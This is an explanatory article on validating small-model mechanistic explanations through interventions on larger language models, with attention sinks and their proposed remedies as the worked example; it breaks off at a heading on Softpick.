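# Testing small-model explanations by transferring interventions to large models

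## What does it mean to test a small-model explanation on a large model?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have billions or hundreds of billions of them. Finding out why such a network does something odd usually means training it several times with one thing changed, and few researchers can afford that at full size. They therefore often reproduce the behaviour in a small network, work out which mechanism produces it there, and offer a small-model explanation, which is the claim that the same mechanism produces the behaviour in larger networks. "Small" and "large" are relative terms that mean little without parameter counts, since a network of 1.7 billion parameters is the small model in one experiment and would be the large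 one in another.

Researchers usually study a large model's behavior in small models because the experiments take less compute. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) describes reports of large training runs that became unstable under settings that caused no trouble in smaller ones. These failures were hard to investigate because reproducing them took so much compute. Raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, made two of these instabilities appear in small models as well.

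Studying a small model cannot show that a large one works the same way. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) treat this as a matter of external validity, a social science term for whether a finding holds outside the setting of the experiment. They argue that experiments on small stand-ins cannot settle the question without further experiments at a larger scale. One such experiment is an intervention, in which researchers use the explanation to predict what a change to the large model's architecture, training or activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) should do, and then make that change.

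### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original design), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Transformers also contain normalization steps, which rescale a vector to a standard overall size so that the numbers stay in a workable range.

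Feed-forward layers process each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how well the two match, and the value is the content that the head passes on when the match is good. A function named softmax turns the scores into weights. For the token at position $i$, the weight on the token at position $j$ is

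$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $d_k$ the number of entries in each. The sum stops at $i$ because a language model may not use text that comes later. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and writes the result, after one more linear step, to the residual stream.

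A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one by construction, so the head must distribute a total weight of one even when no earlier token is relevant. Some explanations of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their meaning, start from this constraint.

After the last layer, another softmax converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text. The loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for a token given probability 0.01, so a lower loss means better prediction.

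### The four steps

To test a small-model explanation on a large model, researchers first reproduce a phenomenon in a small model and explain it there. They use the explanation to choose an intervention and predict its effect, then apply the intervention to a large model and compare the result with the prediction.

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model writes code and sometimes leaves a bracket open. It does so in 2% of cases when the bracketed passage is 40 tokens long and in 12% when it is 400 tokens long. A researcher trains a 10-million-parameter model on similar code and finds the same rise with length. This step can fail because some behaviours appear only above a certain size and, as König and colleagues point out, nobody can study those in a smaller model.

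Next she looks for the mechanism and finds a head in the small model that gives the open bracket a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. With 40 tokens, softmax puts a weight of $e^5/(e^5+39)$, or 0.79, on the bracket. With 400 tokens the weight is only 0.27, because the other 399 tokens each take a small share. Her explanation is dilution, meaning that in long passages the signal from the bracket becomes too faint for the later layers to use.

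Explanations of this kind are usually simpler than the networks they are meant for. Elhage and colleagues hoped to find patterns that would later apply to larger models. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and they left normalization out of the mathematics. GPT-3, their example of a large model, has 96 layers and includes both feed-forward layers and normalization. They did not try to apply the findings to larger models in that paper, so they completed the four steps only up to the explanation.

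The bracket researcher reasons that if dilution is the cause, multiplying the head's scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens should fix it. She chooses $\ln n / \ln 40$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This leaves a 40-token passage unchanged and raises the weight on the bracket at 400 tokens from 0.27 to 0.89. She predicts that in the large model, the share of open brackets at 400 tokens will fall from 12% to about 2%, the share at 40 tokens will stay at 2%, and the training loss on ordinary prose will not change. A predicted effect should include the direction and size of the change, and what will stay the same.

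Finally she trains the 7-billion-parameter model twice, with the factor and without it, keeping everything else the same. König and colleagues have a compact notation for such a comparison:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

Here $\psi$ is the training recipe (architecture, data, settings), $a$ is the change, $y$ is the outcome of interest, $\varnothing$ stands for no change, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random variation between training runs. In the bracket case, $y$ is the share of open brackets at 400 tokens, and the researcher has predicted that $\tau$ will be about −10 percentage points. The transfer succeeds if she measures a value close to −10 and the quantities that should not change stay the same, but it fails if she measures −1. Her earlier experiment measured $\tau$ for a different, scaled-down recipe, so the two values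 may differ.

### Remedies, ablations and steering

The logarithmic factor is a remedy, a change to architecture or training meant to remove an unwanted phenomenon. A remedy is often easy to add to a large model, since the same few lines of code will work. But the large model's existing parameters were learned without it, so the researcher has to train the model again, which is the expense she used a small model to avoid. For most research groups, this expense limits how large the "large" model can be.

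An ablation switches off or replaces a component of a trained model to see what depended on it, without any retraining. In the bracket case, the researcher could switch off the head she found. If her account is right, the small model should then leave brackets open at short distances too. To repeat this in the large model, she has to identify the corresponding head by what it does rather than by its position, because the same function need not be in the same place in separately trained networks.

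Induction heads are the standard example of a component that researchers can recognise in this way. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe them as heads that match the current token to an earlier occurrence, attend to the token that followed it, and make that token more likely to come next. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head makes "sat" more likely. This description specifies no layer or model size, so researchers can search any transformer for heads that fit it. They may find several, or find that the function is spread over many components. Millière and Buckner also note that researchers can deactivate many heads in trained language models with little visible effect, so an ablation that changes nothing does not by itself show that the large model lacks the mechanism.

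Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common method averages the activations over prompts that show some behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that do not, and takes the difference as a vector $v$. During use, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ at a chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the bracket case, $v$ might be the direction that distinguishes "inside an open bracket" from "outside", and adding it outside any bracket should make the model write a closing one.

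A direction from a small model can't be added directly to a larger model's activations when the two differ in size. The residual stream of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, has 2,304 entries per token, while that of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted a map from the small model's activations to the large model's. They ran the same text through both models (ten million tokens for the base models), recorded activations at a similar relative depth, and found the matrix and offset that best predicted the large model's activations from the small model's. They then used the map to convert steering vectors from the small model for use in the large one. Steered with a converted 2B vector for mentions of dogs, the 9B model continued a sentence about gullibility and confusion with "a dog-catcher in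 this neighborhood". On most of the multiple-choice tasks they tested, converted vectors shifted the large model's answers in much the same way as vectors built in the large model itself.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, transferred a direction to much larger models and set the criteria for success beforehand. He studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and often interrupt it with a "Wait" and a check. He used a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to obtain a direction that suppresses these interruptions, then mapped it into models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. In each larger model, the direction had to save a percentage of generated text within five points of the small model's saving, remove at least 85% of paragraphs of doubt, and change accuracy by at most one percentage point worse than the change in the small model. All three larger models met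 the criteria on 400 mathematics questions. They saved 31.9%, 30.2% and 35.1% of the text, compared with 30.2% for the small model.

The agreement in savings is limited evidence because Vitenko tuned the strength $\alpha$ separately for each model, on other questions, to match the small model's saving as closely as possible. The control experiments matter more because random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer, so neither the mapping nor adding a large vector can alone explain the effect.

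### Resemblance and recipes

Comparing two models is not a test of this kind, because it involves no intervention on either model. Before they steered anything, Bello and colleagues compared catalogues of 16,384 features each, extracted from the two Gemma models. They found that a linear map reproduced one catalogue from the other with much less error than it did for random matrices of the same size. This is evidence that the two models represent similar things, but not evidence of which representations the large model uses. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, even though the ripples do not use the word. They adopt an interventionist account of causation, on which $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ only if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while everything else stays fixed.

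Resemblance can still be a reason to expect an intervention to transfer. *Position* (2025), a paper urging AI companies to release small counterparts of their large models, argues that because internal representations are similar, an intervention found in a model of 1 billion parameters should continue to steer the same concepts in one of 70 billion. Testing that prediction requires intervening in the larger model. The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. Vitenko had trained a tool on the 1.7-billion model that puts its activations into words and rebuilds them from the words. On ordinary text, the tool recovered 63% of the variance in that model's own activations but only 33% and 39% in the models of 8 and 30 billion, even with fitted maps. The direction obtained from the tool nevertheless steered the larger models well.

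Adopting a recipe because it lowered the loss or raised a score is the other practice similar to this test. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer replaced the ordinary feed-forward layer with gated versions, which multiply one part of the layer's computation by another that also depends on the input. The basic gated layer raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 72.76 to 73.95. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Gated layers have since been widely successful, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. If a gated layer also lowers the loss of a larger model, the recipe has transferred, but the result doesn't test any explanation of why it works.

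Choosing recipes at small scale can fail for reasons unrelated to mechanisms. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute many past failures to careless tuning of settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 random settings at each model size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss, and they needed 256 to estimate one accurately. Small models were more sensitive to these settings: about 8% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. With thorough tuning, they could determine by comparing losses, without explaining why, that normalization works better before each layer's computation than after it, and that this advantage grows with model size.

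The same training run can be used to recommend a recipe or to test an explanation. If the bracket researcher had reported only that her factor lowered the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model, she would have been recommending a recipe. Her predictions about brackets at 400 tokens, and about what would stay the same, test the dilution explanation. People often claim that we learn more from such tests when the transfer fails than when it succeeds, but this needs checking against actual cases.

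## What do small models say causes attention sinks?

Researchers have explained attention sinks in small models in enough detail to derive remedies. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Image models also have sinks, typically on patches of plain background.

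The common explanation is that softmax forces a head to distribute attention weight even when no earlier token is relevant, so the weight collects on a token that carries little information. This explains why a head might need a sink, but not how one forms during training or why it becomes so extreme. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studies those questions in transformers of one to three layers.

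Sinks usually come with two other oddities at the same token. In a value-state drain, the token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. In a residual-state peak, its residual-stream vector has a much larger norm (length) than those of other tokens, except in the first and last layers. Researchers also call these peaks massive activations, because a few channels hold the extreme values. In Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues found a sink, a drain and a peak at the marker that opens the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." Engineers need to treat such extreme tokens specially when they store a model's numbers at lower precision or run it on very long texts.

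### The Bigram-Backcopy task

Guo and colleagues designed the Bigram-Backcopy task so that attention is useful at some positions and useless at others. Each sequence opens with a start marker and continues with tokens from a vocabulary of 64 characters. Normally the next character depends only on the current one, according to fixed bigram probabilities that they estimated from a small Shakespeare text. The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the next character copies the one before the trigger, so "a" followed by "t" leads to another "a".

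A transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer, trained on sequences of 256 tokens, made close to optimal predictions after 10,000 steps. At trigger tokens, the head attended to the preceding character. At the other 61 characters, it attended mostly to the start marker, which had the smallest value vector in the sequence. The head is therefore active at triggers, where it adds substantially to the residual stream, and dormant elsewhere.

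Ablations confirmed this division of labour. Zeroing the attention head made the model copy worse than random guessing but left its bigram predictions as good as before. Zeroing the feed-forward layer made the bigram predictions nearly random, while copying stayed well above chance. *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) reran the task and also found a sink and a value drain in an ordinary transformer.

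### How a head falls silent

A simplified version of the model shows why a dormant head needs both a strong sink and a small value. Guo and colleagues call the score before softmax an attention logit. They set all the logits of a non-trigger token to zero, except for its logit on the start marker, and assumed that the feed-forward layer had already learned the bigram table. For a non-trigger character $v$, the model's output before the final softmax is then

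$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha_v}}{e^{\alpha_v}+M}\,\beta + \sum_k \frac{M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha_v}+M}\,e_k$$

Here $p_v$ holds the correct probabilities for the next character, $\alpha_v$ is the logit on the start marker, and $\beta$ is the marker's value vector, with one entry per character. $M$ is the number of ordinary tokens so far, and $M_k$ of them are the character $k$. Each occurrence of $k$ has a value of size $\xi_k$, which makes predicting $k$ again more likely ($e_k$ has a 1 in entry $k$ and zeros elsewhere). The first term alone gives the correct probabilities, so the head should add nothing, or else the same amount to every entry, which softmax cancels.

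For example, a passage of 200 characters might contain "a" 20 times, with $\xi_a$ equal to 4. If the sink logit is 0, the marker gets a weight of 1/201, and the head adds $20 \times 4/201$, or about 0.40, to the output for "a". That raises the odds of "a" by 49% relative to a character that hasn't occurred. If the logit is 10, then $e^{10}$ is about 22,026 and the marker's weight is 0.991. The 20 occurrences of "a" now add only 0.0036, which raises the odds by less than half a percent.

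But the head now outputs nearly all of the marker's value. If that value's entry for "a" were 3 and its other entries zero, the head would multiply the odds of "a" by almost 20, which is far worse than having no sink. With an entry of 0.01, the odds would change by 1%. A large sink logit suppresses the text's contribution, and a near-zero value keeps the sink from contributing.

### Mutual reinforcement

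In the one-layer model, both kinds of prediction error were almost gone after 1,000 training steps, but the sink logit kept rising and the marker's value kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this by mutual reinforcement. When the marker gets more attention, its value can do more harm, so training shrinks the value. The smaller value then makes it safer to move even more attention to the marker.

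Their Theorem 2 makes this precise for the simplified model under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Only the sink logits $\alpha$ and the marker's value $\beta$ change during training. The theorem leaves out errors at trigger tokens and assumes the character counts $M_k$ are the same at every position.

The first part holds $\beta$ fixed, with the same number in every entry. The logits then grow as

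$$\alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t \cdot \mathbf{1} + r(t)$$

where $t$ is training time, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $r(t)$ stays bounded. The one half comes from the way the gradient fades. Once $\alpha$ is large, its rate of growth is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$, so $e^{2\alpha}$ grows at a constant rate and $\alpha$ itself grows as half the logarithm of time. Training ten times longer adds about 1.15 to the logit.

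The second part holds the logits fixed at a common value $\alpha$. The marker's value then converges to

$$\beta^* = \left[\bar\beta(0) + e^{-\alpha}\bar B\right]\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha}\, M \circ \xi$$

where $\bar\beta(0)$ is the average of its initial entries, $\bar B$ is the average of the products $M_k\xi_k$, and $M \circ \xi$ is the list of those products. For a large $\alpha$ the terms with $e^{-\alpha}$ vanish, and every entry approaches the initial average. If the entries start as random numbers around zero, the norm of the vector falls by a factor of roughly the square root of the vocabulary size, which is 8 for 64 characters. What is left has no effect on the prediction, because it is the same for every character.

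The third part shows that both can stop changing at any point where all non-trigger tokens have the same logit $\alpha$ on the marker and $\beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha} M \circ \xi$ for some constant $c$. All of these points minimise the loss, including those where $\alpha$ is small and there is no sink. In the example with a logit of 0, an entry of −80 for "a" in the marker's value would exactly cancel the contribution of the 20 occurrences. This works only if every passage contains "a" exactly 20 times, as the theorem assumes, but real sequences violate that assumption. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem permits solutions without a sink, and report that in practice the trained models end up with a large $\alpha$.

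The fit with the one-layer transformer is good but partial. The sink logit, measured relative to the average of the other logits, grew roughly with the logarithm of time between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then grew faster before levelling off around 100,000 steps. Guo and colleagues rescaled the curves to run from 0 to 1, so they compared the curves' shape but not the factor of one half. They also trained the transformer with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, while the theorem is about plain gradient descent.

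### Why the residual peaks need more layers

One-layer and two-layer transformers did not develop residual-state peaks on this task, but three-layer transformers did, as did a model with two full layers and an extra feed-forward layer. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the whole first layer of that last model, the second layer's sink and value drain disappeared. They conclude that the peak contributes to the sink, although zeroing the layer also removes everything else it does.

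During training with Adam, the norm of the start marker grew linearly. Guo and colleagues suggest that the gradient shrinks as the vector grows, because the next layer normalizes its input and further lengthening has less and less effect on the output. Adam still takes steps of nearly constant size if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, because it divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so the growth should stall. A simulation with a single number in place of the vector matched these predictions for both optimizers, but Guo and colleagues call the mechanism only a potential one.

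### Checks in models with 7 billion parameters

The small models yield several predictions about large ones. The first four rows of this table follow Guo and colleagues' summary of how well their theory, toy experiments and large-model measurements agree. The other three rows add the ablation and the remedies.

| Prediction | Theory | Toy experiments | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink logit grows with the logarithm of training time | Consistent | Consistent | Inconclusive |
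| The norm of the sink's value falls steadily | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The residual norm of the sink grows linearly | Inconclusive | Consistent | Consistent |
| All other tokens have nearly the same logit on the sink | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Zeroing a head does little harm where it is dormant | Not covered | Consistent | Consistent |
| ReLU in place of softmax prevents sinks and value drains | Predicted | Consistent | Not tried |
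| SGD in place of Adam prevents residual peaks | Tentative | Consistent | Not tried |

The ablation targeted one attention head in Llama 2-7B, L16H25 (layer 16, head 25, counting from zero). This head spread its attention in varied patterns on computer code from GitHub but attended to the sink on Wikipedia prose. Zeroing it clearly raised the loss on code and barely changed the loss on prose. An ablation without effect shows little by itself, so the contrast matters more than the result on prose. It shows that the head's attention pattern indicates whether the head matters for each kind of text.

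Guo and colleagues chose L16H25 because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret. They also describe two other heads in the same layer. One is dormant more often on code than on prose, and the other switches between active and dormant without any visible difference between the two kinds of text. So the active and dormant phases occur in a large model, but we can't tell from a few selected heads how many of its sinks arise this way.

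Testing the predictions about training requires a model with publicly released checkpoints, such as OLMo-7B. Guo and colleagues examined its layer 24 at checkpoints up to step 449,000. The attention on the sink tokens rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1 and stayed there. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000 the sinks' values shrank while the sink logit rose, and the residual norm of the first token grew linearly throughout. When they appended 128 different tokens to the same short text, the logits on the sinks varied much less than the logits on other words, which they say nobody had documented before.

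They mark the logarithmic growth of the sink logit as inconclusive for large models. The logit rose approximately logarithmically between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but their checkpoints give only four points in that range, which many other curves would also fit.

OLMo differs from the toy model in one respect. OLMo's developers trained it without a start marker, but its first token still becomes a sink, even when the words of the text are in random order. When Guo and colleagues removed the start marker from the Bigram-Backcopy task, the first token did not become a sink, and triggers and delimiters seemed to become sinks instead. Their explanation for why the marker becomes the sink is that every later token can attend to it. That is equally true of an ordinary first token, so something else in OLMo, perhaps the way it encodes position, must contribute.

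All the evidence from OLMo is observational. Mutual reinforcement is a causal claim, which implies that the sink's value would stop shrinking if attention no longer collected there. The curves move together, as this implies, but they would also do so if a third factor drove both. Testing the claim in OLMo would require retraining it with one side of the loop disabled, which Guo and colleagues did only in the toy model.

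### Two remedies in the toy

One remedy replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights no longer have to sum to one, so a head can output nothing by giving every token a weight of zero. Guo and colleagues predicted that this would break the loop. The one-layer model reached the best possible loss on both parts of the task within 200 steps, and the start marker's logit did not grow, nor did its value shrink. In the three-layer model, ReLU attention also prevented the residual peaks.

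The other remedy replaces Adam with SGD and keeps the same architecture. In the three-layer model, this removed the residual peaks but not the attention sinks. A sink can therefore occur without a residual peak, at least in this model, although ablating the first layer suggests that a network trained with Adam uses one.

If these results transfer to a large model, using ReLU attention should remove sinks, value drains and peaks together, while training with SGD should remove the peaks but leave the sinks. If the sinks also vanished with SGD, that would count against the explanation. Guo and colleagues suggested only that such changes might help large models, and left open whether removing these phenomena would improve a model at all. As a next step, they proposed pretraining a model of GPT-2's size (at most 1.5 billion parameters).

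### Ran-Milo's necessity proof

Guo and colleagues describe how training could produce a sink, but their theorem also permits solutions without one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that on a related task every accurate softmax model must have a sink, however it was trained.

In his trigger-conditional task, each token is a vector. Three entries mark it as the first token, the trigger or an ordinary token, and the remaining entries hold random content drawn from a continuous distribution. The first token has no content. Each sequence has one trigger at a random position $j$, and there the model must output the average of all the tokens after the first, up to and including the trigger:

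$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}$$

It must output zero at every other position. Ran-Milo modelled this on heads that other researchers had found in large models, including L16H25 and a Gemma 7B head that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

His first theorem concerns a single layer of softmax attention. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model whose worst-case error is below $\eta$ has, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

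$$a_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

at all non-trigger positions $i$, where $a_{i,1}$ is the weight on the first token. As the error goes to zero, nearly all the attention has to go to the first token.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model gives some ordinary token a substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. Contributions from several tokens might cancel, but the model must also output zero near the start of a sequence, where there are few other tokens to cancel against. Ran-Milo concludes that the value computation must map the token to nearly zero. Now take two such tokens that differ clearly in one content entry, and place each of them just before a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the outputs are almost the same because both tokens were mapped to nearly zero, so at least one output must be wrong. Random content therefore rules out the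 cancellation that fixed character counts allowed in Guo and colleagues' theorem.

For models with several layers, the result is weaker and guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. This agrees with Ran-Milo's experiments on 16-token sequences. In a model with four layers of four heads each, some heads had strong sinks, but one head in the last layer gave the first token almost no attention.

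These theorems cover stacks of attention layers without feed-forward layers or residual connections, although the multi-layer experiments did include residual connections. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) point out that the theorems also make the strong assumption that any two tokens that can occur together anywhere in a sequence can also occur at exactly the second and third positions. Their more general result drops this assumption and takes positions into account. It instead requires the token vectors to meet certain geometric conditions, which they found hold in pretrained language models.

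They also show that whether a head needs a sink to switch off depends on what counts as off. A sink is the only way to make the output exactly zero, but if it is enough that no information moves between positions, each token can attend to itself instead. The head then acts like a small feed-forward layer. In Gemma 7B, 9.5% of heads place at least 40% of their attention on the token itself, compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B. Sinks may be more common because they need smaller parameters than self-attending heads for a wide range of tasks.

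Ran-Milo's third theorem shows that attention without normalization can solve the task perfectly without a sink. He proves this by constructing a one-layer model with ReLU attention that gives the first token a weight of zero at every non-trigger position. The theorem doesn't show that trained models will avoid sinks, but those in his experiments did, with one, two and four layers.

The proof for softmax uses only two properties: the weights sum to at least some positive constant, and adding a token never raises the weight on any other token. Ran-Milo therefore expects little benefit from remedies that preserve both properties, such as penalising attention to the first token or spreading the weight more evenly. On tasks of this kind, these remedies should either make it harder for the head to output nothing or move the sink to another token, head or layer. ReLU attention and gated attention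 should work. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that can be close to zero.

Guo and colleagues also predict that sinks disappear without normalization. If removing normalization eliminated sinks in a large model, the result would therefore support both accounts and could not by itself establish mutual reinforcement. Both accounts also assume that a sink's value is negligible. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how a sink in an image model can instead hold content that the head broadcasts to many positions. Such a sink would be useful even if the head could output zero.

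## Do attention-sink remedies work in larger models?

The small-model accounts all predict that training should stop producing sinks if a head doesn't need one to output nothing. Researchers have tried remedies based on this idea in models with up to 15 billion parameters. Most of the remedies reduced or removed the sinks, though some also raised the loss. The exception is a gate designed to break mutual reinforcement, which removed sinks in the toy model but doesn't seem to remove them in larger ones.

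To compare models, researchers need a way to count sinks. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the sink rate. For each head they average the attention that all positions in a text give to the first token, and they count the head if this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left[\bar a_1^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\right]$$

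Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads in each, and $\bar a_1^{(l,h)}$ the average for head $h$ of layer $l$. They chose a threshold of 0.3, though they acknowledge that no principle favors that value, and they fixed the text length at 64 tokens because the rate falls as texts get longer. By this measure, 99.0% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77.0% of those in GPT2-XL have a sink. Other groups use other texts, so it is safest to compare sink rates within one study.

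### A gate derived from mutual reinforcement

*Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (October 2025) derives a remedy directly from mutual reinforcement, the loop between a sink's growing attention and its shrinking value. The remedy gives each token a gate computed from the token's own value vector:

$$g_j = \sigma(w \cdot v_j), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, g_j\, v_j$$

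The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $w$ is a learned vector, and $z_i$ is the head's output at position $i$. When the gate is near zero, token $j$ contributes almost nothing, however much attention it receives.

The argument for this design rests on gradients. In ordinary attention, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to a value vector is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

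A sink has weights $a_{ij}$ close to one, so it receives almost the full pressure to shrink. With the gate, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij}\left(g_j I + g_j(1-g_j)\,w v_j^{\top}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Both terms in the bracket contain $g_j$, so the pressure vanishes when the gate closes, and the value can keep its normal size. The gate's designers predicted that this would prevent both the value drain and the sink. On the Bigram-Backcopy task it did. A gate computed from the token's input vector instead of its value weakened the sink without eliminating it.

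But the gradients explain only why the value survives, not why attention should go elsewhere. A token with a closed gate is as good a place for spare attention as one with a tiny value. The gate also depends only on the token that receives attention. If a head has to copy a word when attending from one position and ignore it from another, the word's gate can't be both open and closed, so to ignore the word, the head still has to attend to a token that adds almost nothing. Ran-Milo's proof supports this, because it relies on a token having the same value whichever position attends to it. A head may have had less need for such a token in the toy task, since attention spread evenly over characters with stable frequencies adds roughly the same amount everywhere, and the rest of the network can learn to subtract it.

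The larger tests used BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, stayed at 4.52 for BERT and fell from 15.95 to 15.49 for OPT. The other main results for these two models concern outlier activations, which aren't enough to tell whether the sinks disappeared. The gate's designers lacked the computing power to test larger models and asked groups with more of it to try the gate. Two later comparisons of gates, described below, provide evidence about the sink prediction.

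### Attention without normalization

ReLU attention had prevented sinks in the toy model. Gu and colleagues tested the same idea with a different function. They trained LLaMA-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, on 5 billion tokens of varied text. They wrote attention in a general form:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{sim}(q_i, k_j)\, v_j$$

In softmax attention, the similarity is an exponential and $Z_i$ is the sum of the similarities. Removing normalization means setting $Z_i$ to 1. The exponential tends to explode without normalization, so they used a sigmoid instead. When counting sinks, they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one so that the sink rates would be comparable.

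Replacing softmax with a sigmoid without normalization lowered the sink rate from 18.2% to 0.4% and the validation loss slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. This changed both the similarity function and the normalization. A model trained with a normalized sigmoid, to separate the two changes, had a sink rate of 30.2% and a loss of 3.74. The sinks therefore depend on normalization, not on the exponential.

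Forcing the attention weights to sum to a smaller constant had an intermediate effect. The sink rate was 9.4% with a total of 0.2 and 3.6% with a total of 0.1. Ran-Milo's proof covers any fixed positive total, so it is consistent with the remaining sinks but doesn't explain why there were fewer. Gu and colleagues show that this change is equivalent to altering the learning rate and starting size of some parameters, so the decline may be due more to training than to what the head needs.

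They then repeated the main comparison with 1 billion parameters. Replacing softmax with the sigmoid reduced the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5%, so the predicted effect also occurred in a model about 17 times larger. This time, however, the loss was higher with the sigmoid (3.10) than with softmax (3.07). Further training on about 200,000 conversations ran as smoothly with the sigmoid as with softmax.

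### Giving spare attention somewhere else to go

Another remedy keeps softmax but gives each head an extra position that no token occupies, where unused attention does no harm. Gu and colleagues added such a position to every head in the 60-million-parameter model, with a learned key and a value fixed at zero. The first token was no longer a sink in any head, but 73.3% of heads had a sink at the added position. The loss was 3.72. Adding a learned value without a key had hardly any effect, leaving a sink rate of 17.5%.

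They also used this set-up to test part of mutual reinforcement with an intervention, which was not possible with the measurements in OLMo. They fixed the added position's value at vectors of increasing length instead of at zero.

| Length of the fixed value | Heads with a sink at the added position | Heads with a sink at the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.72 |
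| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

When the added position had to contribute to the output, attention returned to the first token, whose value could still shrink during training. This is causal evidence that a small value attracts spare attention. The experiment doesn't test whether attention in turn shrinks the value, because the added position's value was fixed.

Two simpler versions give the added position a score that doesn't depend on the query. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, calls the position a phantom and writes the weights on the real tokens as

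$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The sink logit $b_h$ is a learned number for each head. Fixing it at zero adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator, which gives the softmax-plus-one that Evan Miller proposed in 2023. If 100 tokens all have a score of −10, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.01, for a total of one. With softmax-plus-one the total is 0.0045, so a head can output almost nothing by lowering all its scores.

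### Softpick

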